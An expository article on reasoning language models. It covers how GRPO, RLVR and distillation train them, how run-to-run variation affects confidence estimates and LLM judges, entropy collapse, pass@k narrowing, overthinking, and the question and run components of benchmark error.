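# Reasoning Language Models: Run-to-Run Variation, Uncertainty Estimates and Use as Judges

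## How reasoning models are trained and how confidence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In this chain of thought, or trace, the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon the approach if it fails. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. By late 2026, several of the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users switch the reasoning off.

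The model samples its trace at random, so two runs on the same question can reason differently and end in different answers. A run is one complete output, including both the trace and the answer. Anyone who relies on a single run, or who uses a reasoning model to grade other models' work, would want to know how likely the model's answer is to be right.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, of which there are more than 100,000 in DeepSeek's 2026 models. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

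Temperature, written T, controls how closely the sampler keeps to the likeliest tokens. If token i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler picks the most likely token every time. A related setting, top-p, restricts the sampler to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

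Developers recommend different temperature and top-p settings for different models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) followed those recommendations, running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at temperature 1.0 with no top-p cut and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. If one of these models varies more between runs than the other, the settings may explain part of the difference.

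A small chance of leaving the most likely path at each fork adds up over a long trace. If one token in every hundred were a real fork, a trace of 5,000 tokens would have 50 forks. With a 10% chance of leaving the most likely path at each one, only about 0.5% of runs (0.9 to the power of 50) would take the most likely option at all of them.

### From instruction tuning to checked answers

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, more than 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's 2026 models. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then use instruction tuning to teach it to answer them. They collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable.

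Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A model trained in roughly this way to answer directly is called an instruction-tuned model.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts RLHF with training on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with a test suite. Developers don't need a model of human preferences for these tasks, because they can reward the language model whenever its output passes the check. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces the name to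 open training recipes such as Tulu 3.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its earlier DeepSeekMath work. For each question the model writes a group of traces with answers. A program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, a measure of how far that output beat its own group:

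Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of eight traces are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct traces and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Correct traces get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct trace out of eight would get about +2.65. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

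GRPO limits each update with a clip. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full objective and uses groups of eight. In its set-up, an update gains nothing further from raising a token's probability above 1.3 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times. Older methods needed a separate network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished text would turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which roughly halves the memory and computing needed.

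Two features of this procedure matter for confidence. All tokens in a trace share one advantage, so when a trace happens to reach the right answer, training reinforces its false steps as much as its sound ones. The reward also depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a proof, and expressing doubt brings no extra reward unless the developers add one for calibrated confidence.

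### Training on another model's traces

The other way to make a reasoning model is distillation. A stronger model generates traces for many questions, and developers train a smaller model to reproduce them token by token, as in instruction tuning. DeepSeek-R1-8B, one of the models that Del and colleagues tested, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how the routes came to be combined. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's first report, the team wanted to see how far reasoning could develop without supervised examples. They applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and used simple rules to reward accuracy and a format that kept the reasoning separate from the answer.

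This version, R1-Zero, learned to reason. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), lists the problems DeepSeek found with reinforcement learning alone: slow training, unstructured output, and traces that mixed languages. Supervised training beforehand fixed these problems and improved performance. The survey describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant method since then. It also reviews evidence that the reinforcement learning stage narrows the range of a model's answers.

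How much each training stage contributes depends on the case. When Liu and colleagues trained small models to grade text, they first had them copy a larger model's traces (distillation) and then applied GRPO. Most of the gain from GRPO came from reducing malformed outputs, such as endless repetition, from 5–10% to under 1%. DeepSeek favoured distillation for small models, warning in its report that large-scale reinforcement learning "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". The work on small search agents gives some evidence the other way. Training with GRPO, with no distillation step during training, clearly improved a 0.8-billion-parameter model at answering questions with a search tool.

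### Current practice

DeepSeek's own report on its latest series, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a more elaborate pipeline. The team trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or work with tools. Each expert goes through supervised training and then GRPO. More than ten of these experts then serve as teachers for one final model, by a method called on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own traces, and training pulls its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant expert. The quantity to minimise is

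L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ expertᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of expert i, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the expert's. In ordinary imitation the student only ever studies text that the teacher wrote. Here it gets corrections on its own text, including the places where it has gone astray. A model like this has a mixed parentage, and later results that compare "RLVR models" with "distilled models" do not transfer to it neatly.

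The distinction between reasoning models and instruction-tuned ones has also become less clear. DeepSeek-V4 has one mode that answers without a reasoning trace and two that reason at different lengths. Its developers produced these differences by using separate length penalties and context limits during reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Mellum 2 that have separate weights and were trained in separate runs, but both went through RLVR. The Thinking version got harder tasks, including long mathematics problems. So an instruction-tuned model of 2026 may also have had a good deal of reinforcement learning on checked answers.

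### An answer as two draws

Call the question x, the trace r and the answer a. A reasoning model first draws a trace, with probability P(r | x), and then draws an answer given the question and that trace, with probability P(a | x, r). The overall probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the traces the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Take a question on which the model has two approaches. It chooses the first in 70% of runs, and after a trace of that kind it answers 12 with probability 0.99 and 15 with probability 0.01. In the other 30% of runs it chooses the second, and then answers 15 with probability 0.98 and 12 with probability 0.02. So

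P(12 | x) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.699

and P(15 | x) is 0.301. Now suppose a user gets a run that took the second approach. The model writes 15, and the probability it assigns to that token is 0.98. Over many runs, though, it would give this answer only 30% of the time. The 0.98 is correct as a description of the second draw; it leaves out the first. Nearly all the variation in this example, about 94% of the variance in whether the answer is 12, comes from the choice of trace.

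An instruction-tuned model that answers at once has no trace, so the sum has a single term. If the answer is one token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, the token probabilities give the whole distribution. For a reasoning model, the sum has too many terms to compute. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 different strings of 1,000 tokens, and real traces are often longer. In practice, researchers can instead sample K runs, each a pair (r, a), and count how often each answer appears. Del and colleagues treat a pool of such runs as an approximation to the full distribution.

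Three common measures of confidence fit into this scheme. Answer-token probability is P(a | x, r) for the one trace the model sampled. Agreement is the share of K runs that give the most common answer, and it estimates P(a | x) for that answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. This number is itself sampled, and it depends on the trace and answer before it. None of the three is by definition the probability that the answer is correct. For example, agreement is 100% when a model gives the same wrong answer in every run.

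### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a confidence score deserves trust is thus a matter for measurement, on questions with known answers. Researchers ask two different things of it.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of all the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group m by its size nₘ:

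ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

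A third measure, the Brier score, responds to both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Ten answers, seven of them right, are enough to show how far these measures can come apart.

| Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
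|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.31 | 1 | 0.199 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.13 | 1 | 0.019 |

In the top row, calibration is perfect but the scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. Any model can get this result by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. In the middle row, a user who checks every answer scored below 85% catches every error, but one who takes "80%" literally would be badly misled. The two rows have nearly the same Brier score because the better ranking in the middle row almost exactly offsets its worse calibration.

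ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. The middle row puts 80% and 90% in separate groups. If they were combined, the average confidence would be 87% and the accuracy 70%, so the ECE would fall to 0.17 for the same answers.

Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their comparison because models' stated confidence is often on a distorted scale and agreement over K runs can only move in steps of 1/K. Both problems hurt calibration but leave the ranking largely usable. However, AUROC does not show what a confidence score of 80% means in practice. It also normally pools answers to different questions, so a signal that separates easy questions from hard ones will do well even if it does not distinguish good runs from bad runs on the same question.

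It can also be very noisy on small test sets, so differences of a few points on a test like the American mathematics competition AIME mean little. For stated confidence from a single run, Del and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.6 points on 60 AIME problems, compared with 1.0 on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, usually those of another model. It may score one output, choose between two, or give a pass or fail. Liu and colleagues, for example, had judges score each response with an integer from 0 to 9. Developers use judges when no program can check the result, as with an essay or advice. Some also use them in training. DeepSeek-V4 learns hard-to-check tasks from written scoring guides, with the model itself as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

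The two-draw formula applies to a reasoning judge without change. The question x now contains the output under review, r is the judge's trace, and a is the verdict. Liu and colleagues averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the one score the judge wrote. If a judge gives probability 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the average is 7.2. For a reasoning judge, this average still depends on a single trace, and another trace might have led to a 4.

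### What users can see and set

What the developer exposes determines which of these quantities a user can obtain. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a request used, anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but does not return the text of the trace. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, users could request a summary of the trace.

Users also cannot set the temperature or get token probabilities while a model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra do not accept "none". On GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, users can use these settings if they turn reasoning off.

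Anthropic's policy is similar. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it. Requests to include the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs users to leave out temperature and top-p, and its list of baseline settings does not include token probabilities. Users also cannot write the opening words of the model's reply, so they cannot test how the model continues from a chosen start.

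| Model | Full trace | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | hidden | unavailable | unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | hidden | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | hidden, summary on request | no setting listed | users must omit it |
| DeepSeek-V4, on the user's own machines | visible | visible | free to set |

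DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models, so anyone with enough hardware can read the traces, record every token probability and choose the temperature. When the closed models in the table reason, users can measure confidence only through agreement between repeated runs and stated confidence. Users can still set the effort level, but that changes which traces the model tends to write, and therefore the distribution they are trying to measure. Claude Fable 5.2 also determines how much it reasons, and may skip the trace on a simple request.

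Each repeated run adds to the cost, because developers bill hidden reasoning as output. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token reasoning trace costs 40 cents. Running one question eight times therefore costs $3.20, and doing the same for a test set of 1,000 questions costs $3,200.

Access and cost help explain why so much of the controlled evidence on confidence comes from small open models. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their reference judge partly because they could read its reasoning tokens. Del and colleagues used models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, which let them run each question up to 100 times. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The findings from small models may well carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, but that is mostly extrapolation, and outside researchers lack the access to check much of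 it.

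## What reasoning training changes in a model's outputs

Reasoning training makes a model's outputs much longer and can concentrate them on fewer ways of solving a problem. A longer reasoning trace gives the model more chances to correct a wrong answer, but also to abandon a right one. These changes all affect how much answers vary between runs. Researchers can attribute a difference to the training only if they compare models that differ in little else, and few comparisons fully meet this condition.

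### Comparisons on the same base

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) pairs six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces, one was distilled from OpenAI's o3-mini, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. Every model attempted the same 1,500 problems in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once).

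Even here the match is imperfect, because the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and its baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, may have different bases. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the distilled model as built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. Some of the difference within this pair may therefore come from the base model.

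Yue and colleagues tested models before and after RLVR to isolate the effect of that training stage. The starting model was a base model in their mathematics tests, but an instruction-tuned model in one of their coding tests.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared "thinking" and "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3. They ran the instruct versions at temperature 0 and the thinking versions at default settings, so their results cannot show which kind of model varies more between runs.

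| Comparison | Held constant | Not held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gjølbye and colleagues | problems, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, limit of 32,768 tokens | training data, opening of the prompt, base model in at least one pair |
| Yue and colleagues | starting model, prompt, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, token limit | the RLVR stage under study |
| Ozeki and colleagues | base model, problems | temperature, prompts |

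Ozeki and colleagues found a difference that repeated runs would not reveal. They gave the models 200 short inferences, including some that are valid in textbook logic but that ordinary speakers reject. For example, in textbook logic, "2 + 2 is not 5" implies that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. On inferences of this type, the reasoning models agreed with ordinary speakers close to 0% of the time, averaged over three runs.

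### Longer traces with changes of course

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 560 mathematics problems from AIME and the easier MATH-500, and let it reason until it stopped on its own. More than half of the traces exceeded 8,000 tokens.

| Length of trace | Traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9% |
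| 4,000–8,000 | 159 | 58.5% |
| 8,000–12,000 | 198 | 51.0% |
| over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% |

By comparison, two AIME solutions from a 7-billion-parameter base model that Yue and colleagues hand-picked for their paper are about 1,000 tokens each. Models write longer traces for harder problems, so the fall in accuracy down the table does not mean that length causes errors.

Of the 312 traces above 8,000 tokens, 71% contained at least one phrase such as "wait", "let me reconsider" or "I made a mistake". This is a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without then revising anything. Gjølbye and colleagues instead had three small language models label every sentence of the programming traces. In a sample of traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, changes of strategy, expressions of doubt and corrections occurred throughout, while checking came mostly near the end. These behaviours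 were denser in traces for harder problems.

Base models already show these behaviours to some extent before reasoning training. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution in which the model derives a negative number of residents, notes the error, tries again, reaches the false equation 900 = 1924, and starts a third time. Hu and colleagues review evidence that base models already contain internal directions for backtracking, and that training mainly changes when the model uses them. They also cite work in which reflection rarely changed the first answer. A run with many "waits" may therefore have considered only one answer.

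Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether reasoning models differ from instruction-tuned models only in doing the same thing for longer. They recorded the models' internal states during writing, measured how direct a path the states took from start to finish, and removed the part that length alone predicts. In programming, the corrected paths of reasoning models became more direct as problems got harder (a median correlation of +0.41), while those of the instruction-tuned models did not (−0.04). The gap was small in mathematics and almost absent in satisfiability. It also depends on the method of correction, so it is modest evidence that reasoning models use a different process.

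The gain in accuracy also varied by subject. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated each model's ability on a log-odds scale. In programming, the 32-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model scored 2.53 above its instruction-tuned partner. On a problem that the partner solves 10% of the time, the reasoning model would be expected to succeed about 58% of the time. In mathematics, it scored slightly below its partner.

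### Pass@k and the range of solutions

Accuracy on a single run does not show what else a model might have answered. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is right. They draw n runs, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain no right answer. If 2 runs out of 10 are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. The figure for a test set is the average over its questions.

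Pass@k can fall even when ordinary accuracy (pass@1) rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of runs. After training, it solves the first in 90% of runs and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out problems.

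| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 training steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to be right on one try, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell by about 43. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In the coding test that started from an instruction-tuned model, the original solved 23 of about 50 sampled problems. The trained version solved 20, failing on four that the original had solved and solving one that it had not.

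Yue and colleagues concluded from such results that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not teach it new ones. This conclusion depends on whether a single success in hundreds of runs shows that a model can solve a problem. A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once over many runs. The researchers therefore read the traces behind the rarest successes. On the school-level test GSM8K, 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved had at least one sound trace. On AIME, five of six did.

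The check was not fully reliable. Yue and colleagues present the base-model solution with the false starts as correct, but its last attempt contains two arithmetic errors of 100 each. It gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. The coding results are harder to dismiss, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

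The narrowing also did not occur with every training algorithm. Yue and colleagues tried six, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) ended with a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7% on the held-back problems, level with the base model. Part of the rise in pass@1 may have come from better formatting, since base models often gave malformed output and the tests used the same prompt as the training. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which suggests that a stronger teacher can supply solutions the base model lacked.

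### Entropy collapse

The usual explanation for the narrowing involves entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, three possible next tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition of a whole model's entropy, which is the average entropy over the tokens of a response, then averaged over responses and questions. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in this average during training.

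Reward can narrow or widen a model's distribution over next tokens, depending on which tokens it favours. If the model picks one token with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2 at some point in a trace, the entropy there is 0.50 nats. If the common token appears in successful traces, training might raise its probability to 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the rare token appears in successful traces instead, training might raise its probability to 0.3, which increases the entropy to 0.61.

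In practice, training mostly favours tokens that already have high probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, showed mathematically that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and how much training raises it. In their experiments this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Each new batch of traces then contains fewer unusual attempts, which leaves fewer chances for a rare token to be rewarded. More groups also consist entirely of correct traces, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

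The fall is fast. According to a June 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which covered eleven open models from four families, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training. The models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance in the same period. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H as

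R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. On this account a model trades entropy for performance, and when H reaches 0 it can get no further than b − a. In a smaller case, *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with a more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated. It identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the collapse, which agrees with the account above. Entropy starts to fall before reinforcement learning. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy generally decreases as a model trains to convergence, and proposes a way to counter this in the supervised stage.

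But answers can still vary when entropy per token is low. The total entropy of a trace is roughly the average per token times the number of tokens, so a 500-token response at 0.188 has a total of 94, while a 5,000-token trace at 0.070 has 350. Much of this is variation in wording, but a long trace from a "collapsed" model still has many places to branch.

To test whether lower entropy explains the loss of coverage, Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RLVR model until its entropy matched the base model's. On one test, this required raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising a reasoning model's temperature makes its text more varied but evidently doesn't recover all of the solutions that training made unlikely.

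### Efforts to keep or widen the range

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page for users of the verl training software, they report that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Compared with GRPO, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

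Too much entropy can also harm training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which noise overwhelms the learning signal. It also reports that Clip-Higher, a popular remedy for entropy collapse that lets one update raise a token's probability further, prevents the collapse but not a later stall in performance.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compared several such methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the larger model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 when it always took the most likely token. Clip-Cov gave the best average accuracy on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as outputs reached the token limit.

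The same comparison offers some evidence that a method can preserve range with only a small loss of accuracy. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, DAPO had the best single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 (77.2%) and a pass@64 of 92.6%. KL-Cov reached a pass@64 of 94.0% and another method, EP-GRPO, reached 94.8%, which put them 7 and 11 problems ahead of DAPO out of 500.

Researchers separately dispute whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding of Yue and colleagues for standard RLVR. It attributes the finding to RLVR learning nothing from problems that the model never solves, which are the ones where new methods are most needed. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can overcome this.

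Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that their base models lacked. They suggest an explanation for the conflicting results. In experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning led to new abilities when supervised training had first taught the component skills separately, but not when it had taught whole worked solutions. If that holds more widely, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured depends on the training recipe. Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the outcome, so their figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

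### When more thinking loses the right answer

A model may reach the right answer and then abandon it within a single run. Researchers call reasoning for longer than needed "overthinking". Zhou and colleagues studied it by controlling the length of the reasoning trace on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, using budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens and temperature 0. If the model was about to stop before reaching the budget, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they forced it to answer. They counted how often answers flipped from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

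| Token budget | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 |

The accuracy column shows large early gains that shrink and then stop. The flip counts are hard to accept. Zhou and colleagues describe each one as the total from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, but the counts grow as the starting point moves later, which such a total cannot do. The counts are also inconsistent with the reported accuracy. A net loss of 55 answers after 12,000 tokens would eliminate every correct answer on a 60-problem test, while the reported fall is 0.9 points, or about half a problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

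Zhou and colleagues examined 80 cases of right answers turning wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected its answer. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text degenerated into repetition. Appending "Wait" may provoke some of this second-guessing. The researchers reply that accuracy falls similarly among traces that grew long without the added "Wait", but those traces also come from harder problems.

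In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured harmful overthinking without forced continuation. They cut each finished trace after every step and made the model answer from the partial trace. They counted a run as harmful overthinking if some partial trace gave the right answer but the full trace gave a wrong one.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
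|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning still helped overall, by 19 to 33 points. The figures for stopping at the first right answer are an upper limit, since stopping there requires already knowing the answer. They are also inflated in the same way as pass@k, because one correct answer among many partial traces counts as success. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 126 steps, and on a question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Successive partial traces are far from independent, but some of the "lost" answers were probably only passing guesses.

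Caldarella and colleagues argue against this interpretation, based on their tests on questions with images. If lucky guesses were the main cause, harmful overthinking should have been more common on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but it was less common (11% against 24%).

A practical stopping rule did not recover the losses. On the image questions, Caldarella and colleagues stopped the model once its answer had stayed the same for two consecutive steps. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A model may still correct an answer that has stayed the same for a few steps.

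## Why benchmark scores vary from run to run

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of questions, and each answer depends on the reasoning trace the model happened to sample. The score will usually change if the same test is run again, and it would also change with a different set of equally suitable questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the error from sampling traces. When reasoning training narrows a model's answers, it can reduce that error but increase the error from the choice of questions.

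### The variance of a score

Let p_q be the probability that one run answers question q correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the variance of the run's score on that question is p_q(1 − p_q). This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p_q is 0.5, and it is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Averaging the score over K independent runs reduces the variance to p_q(1 − p_q)/K.

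The choice of questions adds a second source of variance. A test of 30 problems stands in for a much larger pool of similar problems, and p_q differs from problem to problem. By the law of total variance, the variance of the average score on a randomly chosen question is the variance of p_q across the pool plus the expected variance from the runs. Averaging over n independently chosen questions divides both parts by n:

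Var(score) = [Var(p_q) + E(p_q(1 − p_q)) / K] / n

The first term is question noise, and the second is run noise, which is the only one that more runs reduce. Miller (2024) gave this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most question-and-answer benchmark results had no error bars. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise.

Suppose a test has 30 questions, and the model answers ten of them correctly with probability 0.9, ten with probability 0.5 and ten with probability 0.1. The average of p_q(1 − p_q) is 0.143 and the variance of p_q is 0.107. With one run per question, run noise has a standard deviation of √(0.143/30), or 6.9 percentage points. Averaging 16 runs per question reduces it to 1.7 points. The total error falls much less, from 9.1 points to 6.2, because question noise stays at 6.0 points.

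If the model becomes more consistent, with a 0.98 probability of answering correctly on half of the questions and 0.02 on the other half, its average score is still 50%.

| Chance of a right answer | Run noise, K = 1 | Total error, K = 1 | Run noise, K = 16 | Total error, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.98 or 0.02 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 8.8 |

With one run (K = 1), the total error is the same in both rows because the two terms always add up to μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the average score. If a model answers each question more consistently, the variance between runs falls and the variance between questions rises by the same amount. The second model's scores would therefore be more stable from run to run, but they would not measure its general ability any more precisely than the first model's, and extra runs would hardly improve the estimate.

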